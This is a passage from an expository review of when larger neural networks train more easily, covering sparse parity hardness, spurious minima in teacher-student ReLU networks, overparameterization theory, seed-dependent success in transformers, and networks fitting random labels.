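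However, a larger network does not always help. Fitting the training data is easier than predicting new labels, and Livni and colleagues review results on prediction that also apply to improper learners. Under certain cryptographic or average-case assumptions, no efficient algorithm of any kind, including one that trains a larger network, can learn every target that a small network with one hidden layer can represent.

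Restricting the weights can remove the difficulty. Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2015), in *ℓ₁-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time*, limited the total size of the weights entering each neuron to L. For a fixed L and a fixed number of layers, their method finds a predictor whose error is at most ε worse than that of the best such network, in time polynomial in the number of inputs and 1/ε, however many neurons that network has. The predictor is not a neural network of the original kind. For sigmoid-like and ReLU-like activations, their bound on the running time grows at least exponentially with L, and they proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that no algorithm can achieve a running time polynomial in L.

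### Sparse parity

A small network can represent sparse parity, but learning it with gradient-based training takes a lot of computation at any network size. The input is a string of n random bits, each −1 or 1, and the label is the product of the bits in a hidden set S of k positions. XOR is the case n = k = 2. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that one hidden layer of k ReLU neurons can represent the function.

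A few examples are enough to determine S. For n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets S. Each wrong set predicts the label of a random example correctly with probability 1/2, so each example rules out about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 51 examples, the chance that any wrong set fits all of them is below 1%.

If a guess S′ differs from the correct set S in even one position, the product of the bits in S′ is uncorrelated with the label and predicts it no better than chance. An algorithm therefore cannot use accuracy to improve its guess gradually.

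In the statistical query model, an algorithm receives averages over all examples instead of individual examples. Each query specifies a quantity between −1 and 1 that depends on the input and label, and the returned average may be wrong by up to τ. Because different parity functions are uncorrelated, the squares of any query's correlations with them sum to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parity functions can therefore change the answer by more than τ from what random labels would give. For all the others, the random-label answer is within the allowed error, so returning it does not distinguish between them.

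With τ = 0.1, each query can rule out at most 100 sets, so the 100-bit example needs on the order of 10^11 queries. For fixed k and τ, the number of queries is at least a constant times n^k, written Ω(n^k).

Gradient descent fits this model if its gradients contain some noise, because each component of the gradient is an average over examples. Barak and colleagues state that, with a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any architecture therefore needs at least n^Ω(k) computational steps, where Ω(k) is at least a constant times k. A wider network gets more averages from each training step, so extra width can make up for less data or time, but the bound on total computation holds at any width.

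Algorithms that are not limited to statistical queries can learn sparse parity with much less computation. If the bits and labels are written as 0 and 1, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in n unknowns, which indicate which positions belong to S. For n = 100, slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations in about a million operations. Sparse parity without label errors is therefore efficiently learnable in the PAC sense, though not by statistical queries. If even a small fraction of the labels are wrong, elimination no longer works, and Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe every algorithm then needs n^Ω(k) steps.

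In 2022, Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training came to the bound. They trained fifteen network designs, including ReLU networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons, on parities of k = 2, 3 and 4 bits with inputs of n = 10, 20 and 30 bits. For every combination, at least one learning rate gave 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, although growth became steeper for larger n. ReLU networks with only k neurons also succeeded, but needed batches of at least 16 examples.

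In most of these runs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that the weights were moving towards the solution during the plateau, although this progress showed up in neither the loss nor the error. Someone who stopped a run during the plateau could therefore wrongly conclude that the network lacked capacity.

### Hardness results after October 2026

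Several results on how much computation training requires relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) or related conjectures. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of the variables makes a 3-CNF formula true. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as 2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))) times a polynomial in the size of the formula. For every c > 0, this is less than 2^(cn) once n is large enough, but it is still far more than polynomial. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. The 2^o(n) in its title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

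The refutation has no direct effect on practical training. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. P versus NP also remains open, as Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* noted in November 2026. The refutation therefore does not undermine results that assume only P ≠ NP or RP ≠ NP, and the statistical query bound needs no unproved assumption.

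| Result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No efficient proper learning of 3-term DNF | RP ≠ NP | Stands |
| Fitting two or more ReLU neurons is NP-hard, even if an exact fit exists | None (P ≠ NP rules out a polynomial-time method) | Stands |
| No efficient learning of small networks, even improperly | Cryptographic or average-case hardness | Not affected by the refutation |
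| Ω(n^k) statistical queries for sparse parity | None | Stands |
| Fitting two or more ReLU neurons to within ε takes time exponential in 1/ε, even if an exact fit exists | Gap-ETH | Lost its support |
| Fitting one ReLU neuron to within ε takes time exponential in 1/ε² | Hardness of densest subgraph | Lost its support |

Both results that lost their support come from Goel and colleagues and apply to networks with bounded weights. Gap-ETH is the hypothesis that no 2^o(n)-time algorithm can distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. An algorithm that decides satisfiability exactly can also distinguish these cases, so Gap-ETH is false too.

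The result for one neuron assumed that no 2^o(N)-time algorithm can approximate the densest subgraph problem, which is to choose κ of a graph's N vertices with as many edges between them as possible. The assumption covers graphs in which no vertex has more than a fixed number of edges. It also fails, because the problem on these graphs can be rewritten as 3-SAT with a number of variables proportional to N, which the new algorithms solve exactly in 2^o(N) time. The 3-SAT version has one variable per vertex for whether it is chosen, one per edge for whether both its ends are chosen, and a circuit of size proportional to N that counts the chosen vertices and the edges between them.

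Goel and colleagues showed that a fast algorithm for training a single ReLU neuron would give a fast algorithm for densest subgraph. This does not imply that a fast algorithm for densest subgraph would give a fast training algorithm, so training a single neuron may still be as slow as they thought, even if densest subgraph turns out to be easier than they assumed.

The refutation of the densest subgraph assumption removes one piece of evidence for the advantage of improper learning. An earlier improper algorithm learns a single ReLU neuron in time 2^(O(1/ε)), multiplied by a polynomial in the number of inputs. Goel and colleagues had relied on the assumption to conclude that no proper algorithm could match that running time. The DNF example does not depend on the assumption and still shows that a larger class can make learning easier, provided that RP ≠ NP.

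## A case where the failing network was already large enough

The DNF example changed the learning algorithm along with the function class. A more direct test keeps gradient descent and adds neurons, one at a time, to a network that is already large enough for the task.

### Training a student on a teacher's outputs

In the teacher-student setting, researchers fix the weights of one network, the teacher, and train a second network, the student, to reproduce its outputs. If the student has the same architecture and at least as many neurons, copying the teacher's weights and setting any others to zero gives zero error. The target is then realizable, meaning the student can represent it exactly, so a lack of capacity cannot explain a failure to learn it. Arjevani and Field (2022) note in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that theorists often assume realizable data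 so that they can study obstacles to optimization separately from limits on what a network can express.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used a teacher with k hidden ReLU neurons and a student with n. Neither network has biases, and each adds up the outputs of its neurons. With teacher weights v₁, …, vₖ and student weights w₁, …, wₙ, the loss is

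L = E[ ½ ( Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x) − Σⱼ max(0, vⱼ·x) )² ],

where E is the average over inputs x. Each input coordinate follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and the teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another.

For Gaussian inputs, this average has an exact formula that depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent on the formula itself, so a shortage of training examples cannot explain the failures either.

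They tested every k up to 20 with every n from k to 20, for a total of 210 pairs. For each pair they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random initializations, with a learning rate of 0.1, until the gradient had almost vanished. A run with a tiny gradient may only be crossing a plateau, so they checked by computer whether each run had reached a spurious local minimum, meaning a local minimum that is not the best setting overall.

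The check uses three numbers: an upper bound ε on the size of the gradient, a lower bound μ on the curvature in every direction, and an upper bound B on how fast the curvature changes. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

−εt + μt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If this is positive for some small t, the loss is higher everywhere on the sphere of radius t than at its center, so a local minimum must lie inside. The loss at the center was also too high for the loss at that minimum to be zero. Safran and Shamir did the calculation in a form that rules out rounding errors, and every minimum they verified lay within 0.000002 of the point where the run stopped. They could not verify the stopping points of some runs, at most 2.4% for any pair.

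### How often training failed

The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at a verified spurious local minimum. No student had more than 20 neurons.

| Teacher neurons (k) | Student with k | Student with k + 1 | Student with k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | 0% |
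| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | – |
| 20 | 94% | – | – |

One extra student neuron nearly eliminated the failures with a 12-neuron teacher but only about halved them with a 19-neuron teacher. With two or more extra neurons, no failures occurred at any size tested, though zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Because failures with one extra neuron increase quickly as the teacher grows, larger teachers may require more than two extra neurons.

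The students that failed to reproduce the teacher exactly still approximated it well. With 12 neurons, the average loss at the spurious minima was 0.021, compared with about 2.05 for the best constant prediction, so these students left about 1% of the variation in the teacher's output unexplained. Someone who could tolerate an error of a few percent would count most of these runs as successes.

Success rates also depend on the teacher. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) reports that students succeeded most often when the teacher's neurons differed both in direction and in the sign of their output weights. A student's similarity to the teacher at initialization also predicted its success better than chance.

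### Inside a spurious minimum

The smallest example has six teacher neurons and six student neurons. Three of the 1,000 runs ended at essentially the same point, where five of the student neurons had each nearly matched a different teacher neuron. With the teacher's vectors as the coordinate axes, each of these five had a weight of 0.99 on the axis of the teacher neuron it matched, 0.31 on the sixth axis and −0.05 on the other four. The last student neuron, which should have matched the sixth teacher neuron, pointed away from it, with a weight of −0.60 on the sixth axis and 0.22 on each of the other five.

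Together, the five well-placed neurons compensated for the missing one. To reach the solution, the last neuron would have to reverse direction while the others lost their components along the sixth axis, and every small step in that direction raises the loss. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) finds a similar pattern in networks with many inputs. The spurious minima fall into families according to how many student neurons point away from teacher neurons, and each family has its own level of loss.

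### Why splitting a neuron opens a way out

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) offers an explanation for why a single extra neuron helps. Suppose a student is at a spurious local minimum, and we replace one of its neurons, with weights w, by two with weights αw and (1 − α)w, where α is between 0 and 1.

1. The network computes the same function, because max(0, αz) + max(0, (1 − α)z) = max(0, z). The loss is therefore the same.
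2. The gradient is still zero. A neuron's gradient is an average of the network's error times the input, taken over the inputs that activate the neuron. The same inputs activate both halves as activated the original, and the errors have not changed.
3. In the original network, moving w a small distance t in direction u changes the loss by about (t²/2)(½ + λ). The ½ comes from the change in the neuron's output on inputs that activate it. The number λ depends on u and on the network's errors at the boundary where the neuron switches on. At a local minimum ½ + λ cannot be negative, but λ alone can be.
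4. After the split, one half can move by tu and the other by −tu. Their changes cancel on inputs that activate both, so the ½ disappears. The loss then changes by about (t²/2)·λ·(1/α + 1/(1 − α)), which is negative if λ is.

The local minimum has become a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead downhill.

The argument needs a neuron with a negative λ. Safran and colleagues prove that one exists, for Gaussian inputs and a teacher with perpendicular unit vectors, if the student has at most k neurons before the split and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most k. Averaged over all directions u, the λ of neuron i is

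[ Σ_{j≠i} ‖wⱼ‖·sin(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σⱼ sin(wᵢ, vⱼ) ] / (2π‖wᵢ‖),

where sin(a, b) is the sine of the angle between a and b. For the student's longest weight vector, the two conditions keep the first sum to at most k − 1. The second sum is at least k − 1 because the teacher's vectors are perpendicular. The difference is therefore negative or zero, and a short additional argument finds a suitable neuron in the case where it is zero.

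In the six-neuron example, the lengths add up to about 5.98, just under the limit of 6. The formula gives an average λ of about −0.05 for every neuron, so splitting any of them creates a direction in which the loss decreases. Safran and colleagues tested the condition on lengths with 500 runs for each n = k from 6 to 100. Every minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any neuron would have turned it into a saddle point. They have not proved that all spurious minima meet the condition.

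This only partly explains the table. The wider network starts from its own random weights, not from a split version of a stuck network, and it can have new spurious minima that the theorem does not cover. An extra neuron also does not improve the loss surface everywhere. Safran and colleagues show that the surface is bowl-shaped around each solution when n = k, but not when n is larger.

Arjevani and Field worked out how many extra neurons remove particular families of spurious minima. One is enough for the most symmetric family. A less symmetric family, with the same symmetry as the six-neuron example, exists for teachers of six or more neurons when n = k. With one extra neuron, it still exists for teachers of eight or more, and with two it disappears. The smallest teachers for which Safran and Shamir found spurious minima also had six neurons when n = k and eight with one extra neuron.

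### A teacher for which width is not enough

With other teachers, spurious minima remain however wide the student is. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed such a teacher in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*. It has two inputs and three neurons, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point at 0°, 150° and 240°. The students also learn an output weight for each neuron, which multiplies that neuron's output. The paper proves that a student of any width n ≥ 3 has a spurious local minimum with positive output weights, and a computer checked the proof.

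At the minimum for n = 3, the student's neurons point at about 320°, 190° and 65°, so none is within 40° of a teacher neuron. Splitting does not help because one of the three has a positive λ for turning, which means that turning the halves of that neuron apart raises the loss. Zimmermann and colleagues could therefore replace it with n − 2 parallel copies and still have a local minimum. This does not contradict the theorem on splitting. The theorem requires perpendicular teacher vectors, and three vectors in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

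A small change to the architecture does remove these minima. A learned linear skip connection adds b·x to the student's output, where x is the input and b is a vector of trainable weights. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that when the teacher's output weights are positive and its weight vectors lie in one plane, a student with a skip connection has no spurious local minimum with non-negative output weights, provided it has at least as many neurons as the teacher. The student can also learn negative output weights, and the theorem does not exclude spurious minima where some are negative. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for teachers whose weight vectors do not lie in a plane.

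The skip connection works because max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2, so the loss without a skip connection is the sum of two parts. The first measures how well the |z|/2 terms match, and it does not change when a neuron's direction flips from w to −w. The second is one eighth of the squared distance between the student's and the teacher's sums of weight vectors, with each vector multiplied by its output weight. This second part can keep a neuron in the wrong place, since moving the neuron may increase this distance. A skip connection can supply any missing linear term, so the second part no longer constrains the neurons.

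With two inputs, a three-neuron student with a skip connection has 11 parameters, and a 1,000-neuron student without one has 3,000. Only the larger student is known to have spurious minima with positive output weights for this teacher. But these theorems describe the loss surface, and Zimmermann and colleagues caution that they do not imply convergence for any particular algorithm. Although a spurious minimum exists at every width, gradient descent may rarely reach it in a wide network.

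### Consequences for the larger-network inference

Like the XOR runs, Safran and Shamir's experiment contradicts the third step of the larger-network inference, that enlarging a network changes only what it can represent. A small network's failure and a larger one's success can still be evidence that the smaller one lacked capacity, though the evidence may be weak. With a 12-neuron teacher, one run each of a 12-neuron and a 13-neuron student would produce this result about 58% of the time (0.585 × 0.997), even though the smaller student has enough capacity. If it had lacked capacity, the result would occur 99.7% of the time. At these rates, the result should multiply the odds that capacity was lacking by only about 1.7.

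Even ten runs at each size can suggest a clear capacity limit where none exists. With an 18-neuron teacher, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten runs of an 18-neuron student would fail, while ten runs of a 20-neuron student would almost certainly all succeed.

Failure at a larger size doesn't prove a lack of capacity either. A student of any width trained to match Zimmermann and colleagues' three-neuron teacher could in principle get stuck at a spurious minimum. Someone who kept adding neurons might then wrongly conclude that the task needed still more.

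These experiments do not show that the inference is usually wrong, because the small network in them was chosen to be large enough, which is rarely known for a practical task. An 11-neuron student cannot reproduce the 12-neuron teacher, because the teacher's function bends along 12 different planes through the origin and each student neuron can add a bend along only one. If the 11-neuron student failed and a 13-neuron student succeeded, blaming capacity would be correct, but a single run of each would look the same as the comparison between 12 and 13 neurons.

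## Why extra parameters can make training easier, and when they do not

Neuron splitting partly explains why one extra neuron kept almost every student of the 12-neuron teacher from getting stuck. Much wider networks can also be easier to train because they start with more random neurons and their weights hardly need to move. Neither of these two mechanisms works on every task, and in some settings extra parameters slow training down or make no difference.

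### A wide network as a parallel search

Each hidden neuron starts with random weights, and some starting weights are much more useful than others. A wider network has more neurons, so it is more likely to include one with useful starting weights. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, studied this effect on sparse parity, where the label is the product of the bits at k hidden positions among n random bits. Their networks learned from a fixed set of m examples.

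Their main theorem uses a special initialization, in which each neuron has a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen bits and 0 on the rest. A neuron is lucky if its s bits include all k relevant ones, which happens with probability about (s/n)^k. The gradient of a lucky neuron differs between relevant and irrelevant bits, and about s^(k−1) examples are enough to detect the difference. A smaller s makes lucky neurons rarer but reduces the number of examples needed.

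With n = 200 and k = 4, about one in 14 neurons is lucky if each starts with 105 nonzero weights. If each starts with 21, only about one in 11,000 is lucky, but a lucky neuron needs roughly 1/125 as many examples. A network of 100 neurons with 21 nonzero weights each has a 0.9% chance of containing a lucky one, and a network of 50,000 has a 99% chance. Edelman and colleagues proved that, for even k and a large enough s, gradient descent reaches a low error in at least 99% of runs if the width is proportional to (n/s)^k and the number of examples is proportional to (s/k)^(k−1)·n²·log n.

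They also proved a version of the statistical query bound that includes the chance of success. Suppose a network has r parameters and trains for T steps, with errors of up to τ in each component of the gradient. Then for at least one parity function, the chance that training picks up any information about the target is at most

2rT / (τ²·C(n, k)),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions from n. About 1/τ² examples give a precision of τ, so the bound puts numbers on the trade-off between width, data and time. For n = 100 and k = 10, a network with a million parameters, 10,000 steps and τ = 0.1 has at most a 12% chance. With ten times as many parameters, the bound no longer rules out success.

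Edelman and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons on 100 to 1,000,000 examples, with n between 50 and 300 and k equal to 3 or 4. They made 50 runs for each combination and counted a run as successful if its test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps. Extra width never reduced the success rate by more than sampling noise could explain, and for some dataset sizes it raised the rate from 0% to 100%.

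Even the ten-neuron networks had enough capacity, because k ReLU neurons can represent a parity of k bits. The jump from 0% to 100% therefore does not reflect a capacity limit, though it looks like one. Tuning may have exaggerated the jump, because Edelman and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings for a network of 10,000 neurons and then used them at every width.

The same authors found that wider networks also tended to do better on 16 real datasets, such as credit records and house prices. Parallel search may be the reason, but nobody knows whether the narrower networks had enough capacity for those tasks.

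### Very wide networks that barely change

In a sufficiently wide network, training can succeed without moving any neuron far from its starting weights. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, analyzed a network with m hidden ReLU neurons,

f(x) = (1/√m)·Σᵣ aᵣ·max(0, wᵣ·x).

Each output weight aᵣ is fixed at random to +1 or −1, and gradient descent changes only the hidden weights wᵣ. If every wᵣ moves by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, each neuron changes the output by about 1/m. Together the m neurons change it by about 1, so each neuron has to move less in a wider network.

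When the weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, a linear approximation describes the network well. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, write it as

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ, although it may be a complicated function of x. The squared loss is then convex (bowl-shaped), so it has no spurious local minima.

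The approximation also gives the speed of training. Let u be the list of the network's outputs on its n training inputs and y the list of correct outputs. With very small steps, u changes according to

du/dt = H(y − u).

The entry of the matrix H for inputs i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ multiplied by the fraction of neurons active on both. The weights barely move, so few neurons switch on or off and H stays almost constant. If the smallest eigenvalue of H is positive, the error shrinks exponentially.

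Du and colleagues proved that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if no two inputs are parallel and the width m is at least a constant times n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H in the limit of infinite width. The squared error then falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). The guarantee holds for any bounded labels, even random ones, so it is about fitting the training set, not generalizing to new data. Once the network is wide enough, making it wider does not improve the guaranteed rate.

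The required width is enormous, since n⁶ is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 examples. Other architectures may need far less. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) gives guarantees of this kind for a shallow transformer whose width grows only logarithmically with the number of examples.

The near-linear regime cannot explain how networks learn new features (the quantities their hidden neurons compute from the input). In the approximation, the features are the components of ∇f(x; θ₀), which are fixed by the random start, and training only changes how much weight each one gets. Edelman and colleagues cite a proof that, on parity, a method with fixed features needs at least on the order of n^k examples to reach a low error, however wide the network. For n = 200 and k = 4, n^k is 1.6 billion. Their own wide networks succeeded with far fewer examples,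 so they must have learned new features.

A wide network does not have to train almost linearly. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) attributes this behavior to the model's scaling and shows that essentially any model can train this way if its output starts close to zero and has a suitable scale factor.

A broader hypothesis is that overparameterized networks train easily because good solutions lie close to most starting points. In 2023, Misiakiewicz and Montanari called this "essentially conjectural" and gave a simple counterexample, a network whose output depends on only k of its parameters, so the others do not help it fit the data. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* that widening a network makes a global minimum more likely to lie near a typical starting point.

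They also proved that solutions have equivalent versions in the wider network where the curvature of the loss is more even. Uneven curvature slows gradient descent because the steepest direction limits the step size, while flatter directions need larger steps. Wider networks converged faster in their experiments. But gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a solution with even curvature, even if one exists.

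### When extra neurons slow training down

*Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) uses the same kind of teacher and student as Safran and Shamir, but with only one teacher neuron. A student with one neuron converges exponentially fast. A student with two or more neurons also converges to a perfect solution, but more slowly, with a loss proportional to 1/t³ after t steps.

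With one student neuron, the loss near the solution is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from v. The gradient is then roughly proportional to the distance, so each step removes a constant fraction of the remaining distance.

Suppose the weight vectors of two student neurons sum to v but point in slightly different directions, each at an angle of about θ from v. On inputs that activate both neurons, their outputs add up correctly. Errors occur only on inputs near the boundary where the neurons switch on. These inputs make up a fraction of about θ of the total, and the squared error on them is about θ², so the loss is about θ³. The gradient is about θ², which gives dθ/dt ≈ −cθ² for some constant c. The angle therefore shrinks like 1/t and the loss like 1/t³.

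The larger student must train for about ten times as long in total to reduce its loss by a further factor of 1,000, while the one-neuron student needs only a fixed number of additional steps. This difference may not matter if the standard of success is loose, but if it is strict and steps are limited, the one-neuron student could succeed where the larger one fails.

Xu and Du's proof that extra neurons slow gradient descent covers only a single teacher neuron. In that case, gradient descent already works when the student has the same number of neurons as the teacher, so extra neurons have no failures to prevent. With 12 teacher neurons, students of the same size as the teacher often get stuck, and the benefit of an extra neuron is much larger than any such slowdown.

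Some transformers also train well without surplus parameters. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied teachers that average selected parts of the input and apply one layer of weights. They proved that a one-layer transformer of matching form approaches the lowest possible loss, with the remaining gap proportional to 1/T after T training steps. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and simplified attention that uses only positions.

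### Success rates in trained transformers

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers of different sizes from hundreds of random seeds, changing only the seed between runs of the same size. The networks trained on additions of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that could not. As the networks grew, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained only one network of each size would probably see the jump but not the gradual rise.

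Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, where a head is a unit that gathers information from other positions in the input. Zhao and colleagues take this point to be the minimum capacity for the task, though failed runs alone cannot establish a minimum. Just above it, a network has enough capacity but usually fails. One-layer networks were perfect on the lengths used in training but never handled the longer numbers, however wide the networks were.

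Larger networks were not always more successful. On a counting task, average accuracy fell as networks grew over some size ranges, although average accuracy among successful runs did not. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall to a lower chance that a run succeeds.

They also tested two language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then retrained each model with 80 random seeds. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, some runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they did not produce valid answers. Runs of the larger model consistently scored around or above random guessing.

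This comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller model trained for two. When the share of MMLU data rose above 20%, all 80 of the smaller models also scored around or above the guessing level, so they had enough capacity to answer in the right format.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints (weights saved during training). They compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task required the model to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, the two largest sizes. Some smaller models learned it too, while others of the same size never did. Larger models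 also learned it earlier on average.

The obstacle was learning where to attend. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. With no other changes, this recovered most of the missing performance.

They then trained small transformers on a task in which each output bit is the parity of three hidden positions among 16 input bits. Adding attention heads made learning more efficient, but making each head wider soon stopped helping. More heads could help for the same reason that more neurons help on parity, by increasing the chances of finding the relevant positions during training.

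When a small language model learns a task with some seeds but not others, limited capacity can still be a cause of the failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest that abilities compete for capacity in small models, and that the initialization and data order affect which ones the model learns. A network might be able to represent one ability but not all those that would lower its training loss. The successful seeds then prove that the network has enough capacity for the task alone, but its lack of capacity for all the abilities together still contributes to the failures.

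### Larger transformers that still struggled to search

Increasing model size did not help in the experiments in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024). Each input listed the one-way connections between the vertices of a graph, along with a start and a goal, and the transformer had to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. A program generated new examples throughout training, so the transformers did not run out of data, and it built the graphs so that simple shortcuts would not work.

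For models with eight layers and a hidden size of 16, the share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew, even after 236 million examples. Saparov and colleagues then fixed the maximum graph size at 31 vertices and trained models of widely varying sizes, with four seeds per size. Larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relation to the amount of training needed to get from that plateau to a solution.

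Too few layers are unlikely to be the explanation. In the successful networks, each layer could double the distance over which the network tracked which vertices were reachable, so eight layers could cover paths of up to 256 steps, far longer than any in these graphs. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) also cites theoretical work suggesting that the number of layers needed grows only logarithmically. A hidden size of 16 may still have been too small for the largest graphs.

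In another version of the task, the transformer had to carry out a depth-first search, which follows one path until it ends and then backtracks. Larger models learned this from fewer examples, but they used more computation per example and much more in total than smaller models. Whether size helps can therefore depend on whether the models being compared get the same number of examples or the same amount of computation.

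The design may have hidden some benefits of size. Results varied widely between seeds, so four runs per size could easily miss a moderate improvement. Saparov and colleagues report using the same learning rate in all their experiments, although the best rate may depend on size. Their main models also had only one attention head per layer, so larger models had wider heads rather than more of them. In the experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, widening heads soon stopped helping. Saparov and colleagues also allow that much larger models might learn to search.

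### What the objection needs

Extra parameters make training easier on XOR, and one such task is enough to show that the larger-network inference is not a proof. The inference is weaker evidence if such tasks are common.

Suppose a small network has enough capacity but fails in a fraction f of training runs, and a larger one succeeds in a fraction q. If someone trains each ten times, the probability that every small network fails and every large one succeeds is (fq)¹⁰. If extra parameters did not affect training, q would equal 1 − f, so fq would be at most 1/4 and this probability at most about one in a million. For the 18- and 20-neuron students of the 18-neuron teacher, it was about 35%. A single pair of runs can make it look by chance as if the small network lacks capacity, but repeated runs are likely to do so only if extra parameters make training easier.

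Suppose the small network consistently fails on a task and the larger one consistently succeeds. Let b be the fraction of tasks within the small network's capacity that give this result. If the larger network always succeeds when the small one lacks capacity, this result multiplies the odds that the small network lacked capacity by 1/b. The odds only double if b is one half, but they increase fiftyfold if b is one in fifty.

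None of these studies measures b for a representative set of tasks. Edelman and colleagues chose parity because it is provably hard for gradient-based training, and Zhao and Baherwani and their colleagues studied abilities already known to appear abruptly. These results probably overstate how often size helps on ordinary tasks.

The value of b also depends on the task. It may be high when a network must find a few relevant inputs among many, as in parity, so a clean split between larger models that consistently learn and smaller ones that always fail would be weak evidence of a capacity limit. It should be close to zero where networks of exactly the right size train reliably, as with a single teacher neuron. A clean split on graph search would be better evidence of a capacity limit than one on parity, because size did not appear to make graph search easier to learn.

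## Measures of capacity that include the training procedure

Researchers often estimate a network's capacity by training it and seeing what it fits. The result depends on both the network and its training procedure, as it did in the measurements of bits per parameter. Several widely used measures of "capacity" or "complexity" also depend on both, so they can give different values for two networks with identical architectures.

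### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with random ones and trained standard image classifiers on the result. A small Inception network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on its training images, and a network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons reached 99.3%. Both did no better than chance on new images. Training used the same hyperparameters as with the true labels and took only a few times longer. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

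Here the same network, trained in the same way, could memorize pure noise, so neither its size nor its optimizer prevented it from memorizing real data. Many researchers had instead assumed that networks generalize well because something limits their ability to memorize.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. One construction gives all n hidden neurons the same weight vector a, so that each input x becomes a single number, a·x. For almost any a, these numbers are all different. Each neuron's bias makes it switch on just below a different one of these numbers. In order of increasing a·x, each input activates one more neuron than the last, and that neuron's output weight can be set to produce the input's label without changing the outputs for earlier inputs. For 50,000 images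 of 3,072 numbers each, this construction needs 103,072 parameters, far fewer than any of the trained networks had.

Changing one training setting stopped a network from fitting random labels. AlexNet, another image classifier, fitted 99.8% of the random labels on CIFAR-10, but the same architecture did not converge on them when trained with weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero.

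### Effective capacity

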